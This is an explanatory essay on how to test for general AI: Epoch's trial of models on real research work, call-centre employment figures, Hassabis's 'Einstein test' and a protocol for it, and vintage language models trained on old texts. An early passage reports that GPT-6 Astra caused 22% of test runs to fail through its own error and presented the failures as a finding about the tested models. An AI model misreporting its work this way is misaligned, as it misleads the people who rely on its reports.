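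Hong and colleagues say that Epoch would have rejected every result or sent it back for revision, and that the models may have met mainly the easier requirements, so a score of 65% doesn't mean that the models could do 65% of the work. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set too low a limit on how much text the models it was testing could write, and 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models, which would have badly misled a manager who trusted the rest of the report.

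When Fable 5.1 designed a graphic, it crowded so much information into the chart that the main point was hard to see, even though it had many examples of Epoch's style. In general, the models did better at well-defined tasks such as coding than at tasks that required judgement.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the trial in November with six newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. None met Epoch's standard for employees, not even the two that led Epoch's index of benchmark results.

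Models that lead on benchmarks failed in this trial, which suggests that such trials can reveal what ordinary benchmarks miss. But Epoch is a single research organisation and the trial covered only a few kinds of task, so it can't measure how general a model is. Epoch also removes tasks that models have mastered. It dropped basic charts from the trial, and partly automated them in its daily work, because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable one on its first try. The score therefore measures performance on work that remains difficult for AI, and it could stay below 100% even as models took over more of the organisation's tasks.

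### What employment figures can show

Employment figures cover far more work than any benchmark, and they reflect how employers spend their own money. Call-centre employment is a natural figure to check, because Ng used call centres in his example of a remote-worker test and AI chatbots now answer many customers' questions.

*After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026), by the workforce-data firm Revelio Labs, estimates that the number of call-centre workers worldwide is 5.3% below its peak in December 2023. Employment was lower than a year earlier at the end of each of the latest eight quarters, but not at the end of any of the 62 quarters before them. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots.

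Timing alone is weak evidence, but Revelio Labs also compared call-centre employment with other office employment in middle-income countries. The two had grown together until OpenAI released ChatGPT. Afterwards, call-centre employment stalled or fell while other office employment kept growing. A general economic slump is therefore an unlikely explanation, though something else that affected only call centres could have caused the change.

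Employment is still growing in the Philippines, where call centres are a major industry. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) cites industry figures showing that companies providing call-centre and related business services added about 60,000 workers in 2025, an increase of nearly 4%, for a total of 1.68 million. Rogelberg (2026), in *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*, also reports that overseas call-centre employment is growing rapidly.

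These figures can be consistent with a worldwide decline if companies are moving jobs from rich countries to cheaper ones. The Philippine total also includes business services other than answering calls. It is still somewhat hard to reconcile with Revelio Labs' finding that call-centre employment has stalled or fallen in middle-income countries, perhaps partly because the two sources count different things.

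A rise or fall in the number of workers doesn't show how much of the job AI can do. Research cited in The Straits Times found that AI assistance helped customer-support workers resolve 15% more problems an hour. A centre with 1,000 workers would then need only about 870 to handle the same number of problems. If lower prices brought in 15% more work, it would still need 1,000, and if they brought in 30% more, it would need about 1,130. The AI is equally capable in all three cases, and it can't do the job without a person in any of them.

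The national figures for the United States are also ambiguous. The Straits Times cites a June 2026 assessment by Yale's Budget Lab, which found no clear relationship between the use of AI and changes in employment. An August study from Stanford found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI had lagged behind that of their peers in other occupations, mainly because employers were hiring fewer of them. The study offers this as an early description of the data, not as proof that AI was responsible. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) likewise suggests that AI's effects may be appearing as slower hiring instead of higher unemployment.

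A more useful figure for an employment test would be the share of customers' problems that an AI resolves without human help, to the same standard as a trained worker. If that share approached 100% in a call centre that did not send its AI only the easy calls, it would be good evidence that the AI could do the job, even if the company had not yet laid anyone off.

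## The Einstein test: rediscovering general relativity

A system could answer every call in a call centre without having an original idea. Demis Hassabis thinks an AGI must also match the scientists who changed how people understand nature.

### Hassabis's proposal

In February 2026 an interviewer at the Indian Institute of Science asked Hassabis what a system would have to do for him to call it AGI. He suggested training a system only on texts from 1911 or earlier and seeing whether it could come up with general relativity (transcript in IISc's *Fireside Chat*, 2026). This theory, which Albert Einstein completed in 1915, explains gravity as the curvature of space and time. Hassabis thought that the systems of the day couldn't pass this test and that success was still a few years away.

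That April, in Y Combinator's *Demis Hassabis*, he described a variant with a cutoff of 1901. The system would have to produce Einstein's 1905 work, including special relativity, which describes space and time for observers moving at constant speed and leaves out gravity. He called it "my Einstein test" and said "maybe we should just run that test".

Both versions come from a broader demand that AGI invent ideas as well as work them out. In January 2026 Hassabis told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, in *Inside Google DeepMind's AI Strategy*, that AGI must have all human cognitive abilities, including the highest forms of creativity. People come up with conjectures as well as prove them, so an AGI would have to do both. In the April interview he said that writing a new set of Millennium Prize problems, as deep as the original seven, would be "another level harder" than solving one. He also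 wanted a system that could invent the board game Go if asked for a beautiful game that takes five minutes to learn and many lifetimes to master.

Judges would find it hard to agree on whether a machine had met these other demands. Mathematicians might argue for years about whether a new problem was worth a lifetime's work, and somebody would have to decide whether a new game was as good as Go. General relativity has known equations and predictions, so a judge can check a machine's answer against them.

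### Wolf's essay

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, had called for a similar test in *The Einstein AI model* in 2025. He had been a straight-A student and was shocked to find himself a mediocre researcher. He could predict what examiners would ask, but he struggled to invent anything that wasn't already in a book. He argues that people are wrong to imagine Einstein as a scaled-up good student, and that AI companies are building very good students.

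Wolf's evidence about genius is mostly anecdotal, but his complaint about benchmarks doesn't depend on it. Even the hardest AI exams consist of questions that somebody can already answer. Special relativity began with the assumption that light has the same speed for every observer, which went against common sense, and nobody had asked Einstein to consider it. In his view, even "move 37", with which DeepMind's AlphaGo surprised Go experts in 2016, was a brilliant answer to a question set by the rules of the game. Fortune (2025) reports that Wolf later compared asking an original scientific question to inventing Go.

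In a postscript, Wolf suggested testing a model on a discovery too recent to be in its training data. An ordinary model would do, as long as it couldn't search the internet. But Wolf estimated that only one or two such breakthroughs happen each year, and each one can't be used to test later models trained on texts that describe it.

### A step-by-step protocol

Hassabis described his test in a few sentences. In May 2026 David Benrimoh, David Harel, Nace Mikus, Peter Stone and Ariel Rosenfeld published a fuller procedure in *Communications of the ACM*, a computer science magazine. It has six steps:

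1. The developers submit their system's architecture, specification and training procedure to a testing team.
2. A committee of experts chooses a historical breakthrough that the system has not seen.
3. The committee puts together a dataset of everything known before the breakthrough and nothing discovered afterwards. The system may train on this dataset and consult it during the test, and the testers make sure that it has no other source of outside knowledge.
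4. The testers tell the system about the unsolved problems that scientists of the time faced. They try not to draw attention to clues that only hindsight shows to be important.
5. Experts act as the system's research assistants. If it asks for the result of an experiment, they supply the result, provided that scientists of the period had it or could have obtained it. If the experiment was not feasible at the time, the system can design another approach, which the experts must see carried out.
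6. The test ends when the system says that it has succeeded, insists on a wrong answer or gives up. The experts verify its answer and compare it with the historical discovery. To pass, the answer must be formally equivalent to that discovery or supersede it.

The developers hand over their design before the committee picks a breakthrough, so they can't tailor it to a particular discovery. But they know modern physics and could carry some of it into the test by choosing a design that happens to suit curved geometry. The procedure would also be expensive, because it requires training the system from scratch for each breakthrough.

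Benrimoh and colleagues deliberately left several decisions to historians and scientists, including the time limit, the choice of experts and the number of breakthroughs a system must reproduce. They also warned that keeping later information out of the dataset would be hard, and people who have since tried to train models on old texts have found the same.

### Retrospective and prospective tests

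The six steps describe a retrospective test, in which the judges already know the discovery. Benrimoh and colleagues also propose a prospective test, in which the system receives everything known today and has to make a new breakthrough in a chosen field. They would prefer to try it on systems that have already passed the retrospective test.

A prospective test avoids leaked answers because nobody knows the answer yet, but judging the result is slower and harder. Astronomers did not confirm that the Sun bends starlight as general relativity predicts until 1919, four years after Einstein finished the theory, and testing a new theory of physics today might require a particle accelerator that nobody has built.

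A failure would also be hard to interpret, because the chosen field might not contain a breakthrough that anyone could make with present knowledge. Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, suggest using retrospective tests to narrow down the explanation. If systems could rediscover old theories but never found new ones of the same importance, the reason might be that the remaining theories in physics are too complicated or impossible to test. Shalyt and colleagues also propose artificial worlds with hidden laws, which would give testers a supply of discoveries that no historical text could reveal.

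A middle course is to test a system on a discovery that researchers have made but not yet published. Benrimoh and colleagues mention an AI system that received only introductory information about a problem in microbiology and proposed a hypothesis that matched unpublished findings. They regard this as a proof of concept for their test, although the hypothesis concerned how bacteria exchange genes and was much less far-reaching than relativity.

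### What a model would know in 1911

A model with a 1911 cutoff would start with much of what Einstein needed. It could learn special relativity and the 19th-century geometry of curved spaces. It might also learn the equivalence principle, the idea that first led Einstein towards general relativity. According to this principle, a person in a closed box can't tell whether the box is standing in a gravitational field or accelerating through empty space.

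Einstein first used the equivalence principle in a 1907 review article. He returned to it in *On the Influence of Gravitation on the Propagation of Light* (Einstein, 1911), which he sent to a journal that June. If a beam of light crosses an accelerating box, the far wall has moved by the time the light arrives, so the path looks curved to someone inside. By the equivalence principle, gravity must also bend light. A training data cutoff of 1 January 1911 would exclude the 1911 paper and a cutoff of 31 December would include it, but the data would include the 1907 article either way.

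The equivalence principle may have been the hardest step towards general relativity. In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that a language model could plausibly derive the theory if given Einstein's physical assumptions, but could not come up with those assumptions itself. He thinks that Einstein found the equivalence principle by imagining what a falling person would feel, and that a model trained on text has no comparable experience to draw on. He supports this with a historical case rather than an experiment, so a successful Einstein test could prove him wrong. The test would need a training cutoff before late 1907, because later data would give the model the equivalence principle.

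The 1911 version would still be hard. Einstein did not realise until 1912 that he needed the mathematics of curvature, and the evidence gave him little reason to look for it. Experiments had shown that objects of different mass fall at the same rate to within about one part in a billion, as Newton's theory required. According to Zahavy, the only known anomaly was in the orbit of Mercury. The point at which Mercury comes closest to the Sun shifts a little on each orbit. Astronomers could not explain about 43 arcseconds of this shift per century, an amount that would take more than 8,000 years to add up to one degree. Many suspected that the cause was an undiscovered planet near the Sun, which they called Vulcan.

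The fifth step of the protocol could give the system evidence that Einstein lacked when he developed general relativity. For example, the system might ask the experts to photograph the stars around the Sun during a total eclipse and measure how far their light had bent. *Introduction to Volume 9* of Einstein's papers explains that no such data existed before the eclipse of May 1919, because earlier expeditions had failed. But astronomers in 1911 had telescopes and photographic plates, so the experts could reasonably decide that the measurement had been possible and supply the modern value. A system whose theory predicted half as much bending would then learn immediately that its theory was wrong.

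### Which answer would pass

In a 1911 paper, Einstein predicted that a ray of light just grazing the Sun would bend by an angle of 2GM/c<sup>2</sup>R, where G is the gravitational constant, M the Sun's mass, c the speed of light and R the Sun's radius. GM/c<sup>2</sup> is about 1.48 km and R is about 696,000 km, so the formula gives 4.25 millionths of a radian, or 0.88 arcseconds. Einstein used slightly different figures and got 0.83. General relativity gives 4GM/c<sup>2</sup>R, or 1.75 arcseconds, because the curvature of space adds an equal amount of bending. In a letter written after his breakthrough in November 1915, Einstein reported that the bending was "twice the previous value".

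A system could get the 1911 number without going beyond Newton, which is a reason not to give that answer half marks. The historian Stanley Jaki points out that the German astronomer Johann Georg von Soldner had calculated almost the same figure 110 years earlier. Soldner treated light as a stream of particles that fall towards the Sun under Newton's law.

Getting the right number for Mercury isn't conclusive either. In 1898 Paul Gerber, a German schoolteacher, published a formula that gives the right shift, based on an assumption about the speed of gravity. Janssen and Renn (2021), in *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury*, note that Einstein later dismissed Gerber's explanation. The training data of a model with a 1911 cutoff could therefore include the right number, derived from the wrong theory.

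The table shows how the predictions changed, in arcseconds.

| Theory | Bending of light at the Sun's edge | Extra shift in Mercury's orbit per century |
|---|---|---|
| Newton's theory, with light as particles | 0.84 (Soldner) | 0 |
| Einstein's 1911 paper | 0.83 | Not calculated |
| Einstein's draft theory of 1913 | About 0.8 | 18 |
| Einstein's equations of 18 November 1915 | 1.7 | 43 |
| Final equations of 25 November 1915 | 1.7 | 43 |
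| Measurements available in 1915 | None | 45 ± 5 |

The two 1915 predictions are stronger evidence together than either is alone. Dyson, Eddington and Davidson explained in their report on the 1919 eclipse that the departure from Newton's law that shifts Mercury's orbit grows with speed, and that it doubles the curvature of light's path. A system that derived both numbers from the same equations could hardly have done so by copying Soldner and Gerber.

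Even then, it might not have the full theory. MathPages' *Conquering the Perihelion* points out that Einstein calculated Mercury's orbit a week before he had the final equations. His earlier version was R<sub>ik</sub> = −κT<sub>ik</sub>, where R<sub>ik</sub> describes the curvature of space and time, T<sub>ik</sub> describes matter and energy, and κ is a constant. The final version, R<sub>ik</sub> − ½g<sub>ik</sub>R = −κT<sub>ik</sub>, adds a term on the left. In empty space T<sub>ik</sub> is zero and both versions reduce to R<sub>ik</sub> = 0. Mercury and starlight both travel through nearly empty space, so the missing term makes no difference to either prediction. The earlier equations, which Einstein was using on 18 November, would fail the protocol's rule of formal equivalence, although they agreed with every measurement anyone could compare them with.

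Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré had most of the equations of special relativity before Einstein did, but they treated the altered time of a moving observer as a mathematical device, while Einstein took it to be time itself. A formal comparison of the equations would miss this difference, which many people regard as the most important part of the discovery.

Einstein might also have failed the protocol because it ends the test when a system insists on a wrong answer, which would have stopped him in 1913. That year he and Michele Besso used the draft theory to calculate the shift in Mercury's orbit. Janssen and Renn describe how Einstein got 1,821 arcseconds and wrote "independently checked" beside it. The result was 100 times too large because the two men had used a value for the Sun's mass that was ten times too large. The draft theory actually gave 18 arcseconds, less than half of what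 they needed. Einstein kept quiet about the result and worked on the theory for two more years.

Janssen and Renn consider Einstein's persistence perfectly rational. A theory that explains part of an anomaly may need correction rather than replacement. According to Zahavy, Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann had already found nearly the right equations, but rejected them because they wrongly concluded that the equations didn't agree with Newton's law for weak gravity. A better rule would let a system withdraw and revise its answers until a fixed deadline. The judges would mark only its final theory and the reasoning that led to it.

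### How the question can give away the answer

Telling a system which problem to work on can be a large part of the solution. Asking a model with a 1911 knowledge cutoff to find a new theory of gravity tells it that Newton's theory needs replacing, which few physicists then believed. Even asking why Mercury's orbit shifts singles out one small discrepancy from all the unexplained measurements of the time. Shalyt and colleagues argue that formulating the question "often constitutes the discovery itself", a view close to Wolf's.

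The protocol's fourth step is supposed to prevent such hints, but one of its own examples contains one. For special relativity, Benrimoh and colleagues suggest asking the system to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks. Nobody had observed this in 1905. It was a consequence of the theory, so the question would reveal one of the most surprising parts of the answer.

The testers could hide the important problem among others. They might give the system 50 open problems from 1911, most of which turned out to have unremarkable solutions, and let it choose which to work on. A physicist who hadn't studied the later history could write the descriptions. Letting the system choose would test some of the judgement that Wolf and Hassabis care about, though a system might fail because it had sensibly chosen a different problem. It could also make a real discovery that the judges weren't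 looking for, and they would need a rule for that too.

### Almost everyone would fail

Nearly everyone who has ever lived would fail the Einstein test. Kantrowitz suggested that a system able to do everything on Hassabis's list would be a superintelligence. Hassabis disagreed because Einstein had come up with new theories using an ordinary human brain, so a system that did the same would only be matching what people can do. He reserves "superintelligence" for abilities that no human has, such as thinking in 14 dimensions.

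That answers the objection for each ability separately, but Hassabis wants them all in one system. He includes the creativity of Mozart and Picasso and the physical skill of elite athletes. No person has combined these with Einstein's ability in physics, so a system that met Hassabis's full standard would be well beyond any individual.

If AGI only has to match skilled adults, a huge number of systems that qualify as AGI will fail the Einstein test. A machine could do the work of every engineer, doctor and physics lecturer in a city without ever finding a new theory of gravity.

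Einstein's working conditions also make it hard to compare a machine with him. He worked on the problem from 1907 to 1915, with a mathematician to help with the geometry and a friend to check his calculations. A system that had to finish in a week without collaborators would be taking a harder test, unless its speed made up for the difference. The protocol's research assistants supply experimental data, but they don't catch errors such as a wrong value for the Sun's mass.

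### Lucky guesses

A single success might be a fluke. Shalyt and colleagues observe that new ideas are easy to produce when there are enough possibilities to search, and that judging which ones are worth pursuing is harder. If a developer let a system write 10,000 theories of gravity and the judges found general relativity among them, the judges would have done the hardest part themselves, with the help of hindsight. The system should have to pick one theory and explain why it chose that theory over the others.

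Repeating the test with different breakthroughs would also help. If a system had a 5% chance of stumbling on each of three discoveries, and the chances were independent, it would make all three only once in 8,000 attempts on average. But history offers few discoveries on this scale, and they often depend on one another. A dataset ending in 1924, suitable for testing whether a system could discover quantum mechanics, would include general relativity. Each test would therefore need its own dataset and newly trained model.

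### A physicist need not be generally intelligent

Programs without general intelligence have already rediscovered simpler laws by searching for formulas that fit tables of measurements. Shalyt and colleagues mention BACON, an early example, and AI Feynman, which recovered equations from a well-known series of physics lectures. If the committee chose Kepler's laws of planetary motion as its breakthrough, such a program might pass the test.

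This kind of false pass is much less likely with general relativity. Shalyt and colleagues sort discoveries in physics into three rough categories: new solutions or predictions, new equations or laws, and new principles or mathematical frameworks. They place general relativity in the third, and wrote in July 2026 that no AI had yet made a discovery of that kind. Zahavy adds that a program designed to reduce errors would have found almost nothing to correct in Newton's theory. It could have accounted for the discrepancy in Mercury's orbit by adding a small planet, as astronomers did.

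To derive the 1915 equations of general relativity from what had been written by 1911, a system would have to read scientific papers, connect ideas from different fields, do difficult mathematics and recognise when it had gone wrong. These abilities are useful far beyond physics, but they would not show that the system could calm an angry customer, notice that a patient was confused or learn an unfamiliar job from a manager's instructions. Researchers once took skill at chess as a sign of general intelligence, and declaring this system an AGI could repeat that mistake.

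### Why a pass would still be impressive

The main strength of the Einstein test is that a system can't pass it by recalling the answer. If the training data contain nothing from after 1911, they don't include the equations of general relativity, so the system has to work them out.

The result is also easier to check than a judge's impression of a conversation, because the check doesn't depend on whether the system seems intelligent or on its charm or writing style. A physicist can put the system's equations through the standard calculation for Mercury, which should give a shift of 0.1035 arcseconds per orbit, or 43 arcseconds over the about 415 orbits Mercury completes in a century.

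Suppose that 10% of systems are AGIs, that 5% of those would pass the Einstein test, and that only 0.1% of other systems would. A pass would then raise the probability that a system is an AGI from 10% to 85%. A fail would lower it only to 9.6%, because nearly all AGIs would fail too. On these assumptions, the test is useful for confirming that a system is an AGI but almost useless for ruling it out.

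The 0.1% figure depends on clean data, which even a small amount of later text could contaminate. If the dataset included a 1922 reprint of a 1905 optics textbook, the model could learn from one sentence in the new preface that starlight bends by 1.7 arcseconds because space is curved.

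## Models trained only on old texts

Several groups have tried to keep such sentences out by training vintage language models, which learn only from texts written before a chosen date. Two are most relevant to the Einstein test. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained Machina Mirabilis on texts written before 1900 to see whether it could rediscover modern physics. A larger model, talkie, was trained on texts from before 1931. Neither project followed the six-step protocol of Benrimoh and colleagues.

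### Machina Mirabilis

Hla named the project after Einstein's *annus mirabilis*, 1905, and hoped that the model would arrive at light quanta, special relativity and general relativity. *Nature：AI重生到1900，这一世抢先爱因斯坦提出光量子* (2026), 网易's Chinese summary of a *Nature* article, describes how he made the model, GPT-1900. It has 3.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and learned from about 22 billion tokens (words or parts of words) taken from books and newspapers. Hla then added about 290 million tokens from more than 2,600 historical works on physics, including Newton's *Opticks* and writings by Maxwell and Faraday.

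To prevent leakage, Hla deleted every document that mentioned Einstein, quantum mechanics, relativity or similar modern ideas. He also filtered out modern prefaces, footnotes and clearly anachronistic words. These filters would catch a misdated textbook chapter on Einstein, but could miss a misdated article that explained that light arrives in packets without using any of the forbidden words.

One task was to explain the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. Hla's prompt supplied the main facts. Below a certain frequency, light frees no electrons, however bright it is. Above that frequency, brighter light mainly frees more electrons, while a higher frequency gives each electron more energy. The prompt also stated the classical assumptions of the time, so the model could look for the faulty one.

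In one reply, GPT-1900 suggested that light might consist of many separate parts with different frequencies. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), which reports on the same *Nature* article by Philip Ball, describes the idea as light breaking up into a great many independent pulses. Hla called this a flash of intuition, but said the model was still far from rediscovering light quanta.

The reply left out that the energy of each quantum is proportional to its frequency, and Einstein's explanation depends on this. If it takes 2.3 units of energy to free an electron from a metal, a quantum of violet light, which carries about 3.1 units, can free one with 0.8 to spare. A quantum of red light carries about 1.8, which is too little, and brighter red light only adds more quanta that are too weak. The phrase "separate parts with different frequencies" explains none of this, and could even be a garbled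 account of a prism, which Newton had used to show that sunlight is a mixture of colours.

The prompt also gave the model evidence that historically came later. Philipp Lenard didn't report until 1902 that brighter light doesn't give each electron more energy, and experimenters established how the energy rises with frequency only after Einstein had predicted it. The protocol would let experts supply such results, but only after the system asked for the experiment.

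For general relativity, Hla gave the model Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a closed lift. This comes close to stating the equivalence principle, so a model that answered that gravity and acceleration are equivalent would mostly have been rewording the question.

Even with these hints, GPT-1900 failed most of its physics tasks. According to 张, it usually imitated the phrasing of old texts without grasping how the phenomena were related.

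### How a modern grader can leak the answer

A model trained only on old books continues text but doesn't reliably answer questions, so it needs further training. Hla used modern models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude 3 Haiku, to write practice questions and answers. Modern models also scored GPT-1900's replies during reinforcement learning, which trains a model to favour high-scoring replies.

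Filtering the old books cannot stop modern knowledge from leaking in through the grader. A grader that knows quantum theory might tend to give four points to replies about pulses and two to replies about waves. After thousands of rounds, the model would talk about pulses, even though it had never read a modern sentence on the subject. Hla acknowledged in the project's log that using modern models made it hard to call the experiment uncontaminated.

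Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) tried harder to avoid this with talkie. *Introducing talkie* describes how they taught it to converse using question-and-answer pairs made from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and letter-writing guides. But they too then used a modern judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its average rating of how well talkie followed instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of five. An earlier, smaller version came out of this stage writing in listicles, which it can't have learned from its old books. Levine and colleagues hope to use vintage models as judges in future.

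A tester could also skip this stage. A model without it can still continue a document, so the tester could write the opening of a physics article in the style of 1911 and let the model write the rest.

### What leaked into talkie

Talkie has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text, including newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. Its makers chose the end of 1930 as the cutoff because works published by then had entered the public domain in the United States.

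They trained a classifier to recognise short runs of words that didn't belong to the period, and removed any document it flagged. Such a classifier can miss later documents and wrongly remove genuine ones. If it treated "atomic bombs" as a sign of a later date, it would catch most histories of 1945 but also discard H. G. Wells's 1914 novel *The World Set Free*, which uses the phrase.

Levine and colleagues call vintage models "contamination-free by construction", but their own results show that this is hard to achieve. Talkie can give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany, and 张 reports that it could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s. Later facts can get into the training data through documents catalogued under the wrong date and through introductions that editors added to old books. Scanning can also introduce them, because the most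 accurate modern programs for turning page images into text are language models, which Levine and colleagues found sometimes insert modern facts.

When someone asked who was president in 1936, talkie named Franklin Roosevelt and listed laws from the New Deal, but dated two of them to 1935 instead of 1933. Such partial knowledge is a serious problem for the Einstein test. A model might make vague, partly correct remarks about light because it had picked up a few stray sentences about quantum theory or because it was beginning to work out the theory for itself, and a judge who saw only the remarks couldn't tell which.

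Levine and colleagues also measured how talkie's knowledge declines after the cutoff. They took nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times* and calculated how surprising the text was to the model, meaning how low a probability the model gave to the words that actually came next. Surprise increased for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. A model with perfectly clean data might show the same gradual rise, because the world of 1935 was still much like that of 1925, so the curve can't prove that no later text leaked into the training data. The measure would be more useful for comparing two filters, since surprise should be higher for events of the 1930s and 1940s under the better one.

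### Learning to program from examples

Talkie's makers have also tested whether models like it can learn something that didn't exist in 1930. They gave a series of vintage models a standard set of problems in Python, a modern programming language, with a few working programs in each prompt as examples. Each model had 100 attempts at each problem and got credit for it if at least one was right.

In one problem, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving every letter five places along the alphabet, so that "a" becomes "f". The model had to write the function that decodes the message. It copied the encoding function and changed a plus sign to a minus sign, which was correct. Levine and colleagues think this suggests that the model understood the idea of an inverse function.

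That may be right, but a model given 100 attempts could also succeed by luck. A model with only a 1% chance of making the right change on each attempt would succeed at least once 63% of the time. All the correct programs were either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. The vintage models did far worse than models trained on the web, though their scores rose slowly but steadily with the computing used to train them. Levine and colleagues say the ability is still far from notable.

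### Why a failure may only reflect scale

Neither model was large enough to show whether the method can work. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six calculations per parameter per token, so their training compute can be compared with that of LLaMa-3.1-405B, the 2024 Meta model that took part in the San Diego Turing tests.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Approximate calculations |
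|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 3.3 billion | 22 billion | 4 × 10<sup>20</sup> |
| Talkie | 13 billion | 260 billion | 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | 405 billion | 15 trillion | 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> |

Meta used about 1,800 times as much computing as the makers of talkie and more than 80,000 times as much as Hla. A modern model as small as GPT-1900 would also be hopeless at theoretical physics unless it could recall the answers. Someone might start out 50% confident that a full-sized vintage model could rediscover relativity, and think that even if it could, a model as small as GPT-1900 would fail 99% of the time. After seeing the small model fail, that person should still be 49.7% confident.

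More computing power would solve only part of the problem, because it can't create more old text. A 1911 cutoff leaves less text than talkie was trained on. An English collection also lacks much of the relevant physics, because Einstein and many of his colleagues published in German. Levine and colleagues intend to add other languages.

Some surviving texts are very hard for machines to read. Older scanning software had turned "emerald green" into "e^merald ^reen" in talkie's copy of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*. Levine and colleagues found that models trained on such text achieved only 30% of the performance of models trained with the same amount of computing on human transcriptions of the same works. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%.

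### Ways around the shortage of text

To measure the handicap, Levine and colleagues built a "modern twin" of talkie, with the same design and the same amount of computing but trained on web pages. Talkie did worse than its twin on standard tests, but removing questions that no one in 1930 could have understood roughly halved the gap. The two models performed similarly on basic language comprehension and working with numbers.

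A twin could also help with the Einstein test if testers first gave both models physics problems that people could solve before the cutoff. A model that can't work out how long a pendulum takes to swing will not find a new theory of gravity, and testers can't tell from that failure whether machines can make discoveries.

Another remedy is to collect more text. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could gather well over a trillion tokens, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. That model would be much better than talkie, but the original ChatGPT often made mistakes in school mathematics. A modern model could write extra text in the style of 1910, but this would let modern knowledge back in. Training on mathematical exercises looks safer, because a program that contains no physics can check millions of answers. However, exercises that concentrated on the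 geometry of curved spaces would still hint at general relativity.

Other researchers use a full-sized modern model and try to disguise the discovery. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues rewrite landmark discoveries as puzzles without the usual technical terms and ask models to reconstruct the solution. This avoids the limits of a small model, but the model might still recognise the problem, much as a physicist would recognise a description of a falling lift even if it never mentioned gravity.

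The artificial worlds that Shalyt and colleagues propose avoid both difficulties. Testers can use the largest model available, and it can't recall the laws because they were invented after it was trained. But the designers also decide what to measure, which is a large part of a scientist's work. Collins makes a similar complaint about BACON, an early discovery program, in *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*. BACON found Kepler's laws in data that people had already prepared to fit them, whereas an astronomer has to separate the data from the noise. A fairer artificial world would have faulty instruments and many irrelevant things to observe.

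### Zahavy's argument that language models can't make the leap

Larger vintage models will also fail if the obstacle is structural. Zahavy argues that they will, using the American philosopher Charles Peirce's distinction between three kinds of reasoning. In deduction, a person applies a rule to a case, for example by concluding that a metal rail will expand in the sun because metals expand when heated. In induction, the person measures many heated rails and infers the rule. In abduction, the person sees a buckled rail and proposes heat as the cause.

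Zahavy thinks that language models have mastered induction and are rapidly mastering deduction. He accepts that they can do an ordinary kind of abduction, which The Decoder compares to a doctor matching symptoms to a known disease. But he thinks they lack "manipulative abduction", in which someone experiments with a mental model of the world to invent an explanation that nobody has yet put into words. His example is how Einstein reached the equivalence principle. Einstein said that words seemed to play no part in his thinking.

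Zahavy compares a language model to Searle's Chinese room because it uses the vocabulary of physics without any contact with what the words refer to. But he goes further than Searle by claiming that this lack of contact will affect what the system can produce.

Zahavy's remedy is a world model, a system that simulates how an environment changes. A program that generates videos may show an apple falling only because apples usually fall in its training data. He wants a simulation in which the AI can act, so that it could cut the lift's cable and see what happens to the objects inside. He sees DeepMind's Genie, which generates environments that respond to a user's actions, as a step towards this.

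### Replies to Zahavy

Part of the idea that Zahavy thinks a model couldn't get from text was in print by 1687. In a corollary to his laws of motion, Newton stated that if forces accelerate a group of bodies equally and in the same direction, the bodies move among themselves as if those forces were absent. This is what happens inside a falling lift. Newton didn't go on to conclude, as Einstein did, that gravity and acceleration are the same thing. But a model trained on old physics books would have started much closer to the equivalence principle than Zahavy suggests.

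Newton's theory left almost no errors for a machine to correct, but Zahavy describes another reason to replace it. Newton's gravity acted instantly at a distance, while the newer theory of electromagnetism worked through fields that spread at the speed of light. He thinks an AI could find contradictions like this in the scientific literature, much as it finds bugs in code, and could even propose a field theory of gravity by analogy with electromagnetism. He adds that finding a contradiction is easier than choosing the right new principles to resolve it. That is probably true, but an AI that could find the contradiction could at least begin the work of replacing the theory.

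The simulation he asks for may not require a new kind of AI either. Current language models can write and run programs, and a short program based on Newton's laws is enough to show that objects in an accelerating box appear to fall together. This doesn't establish whether a model would come up with the idea for the program or recognize why its result mattered.

Zahavy's argument applies to language models, but the Einstein test is open to any system. If he is right, a vintage language model will fail the test, and a system with a good world model might pass. The argument also applies mainly to physics. Zahavy expects mathematics to need abduction too, but with simulations of abstract objects instead of physical ones, so a machine's success in mathematics wouldn't directly refute him.

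### A model that predicted orbits without finding gravity

An experiment on planetary motion gives the structural argument some support. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, on the orbits of planets in simulated solar systems. The model learned to predict orbits accurately, even in solar systems that weren't in its training data.

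The researchers then tested whether the model had found Newton's law of gravity along the way. They gave it a little information about the forces on the planets and examined its guesses for new cases. If the model had been using Newton's law internally, its guesses should have followed that law. They ran the guesses through a program that searches for a matching formula, and it returned a nonsensical one. 张 reports that the model used different incorrect laws for different solar systems.

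A wrong law can make good predictions within a limited range. Under Newton's law, the force falls with the square of the distance, 1/r<sup>2</sup>. Between r = 0.9 and r = 1.1, the straight line 3 − 2r is within about 3% of that value. At r = 2 the true force is 0.25, while the straight line gives −1, so the Sun would push the planet away. A model trained only on nearly circular orbits at a distance of about 1 could make very good predictions with the straight line.

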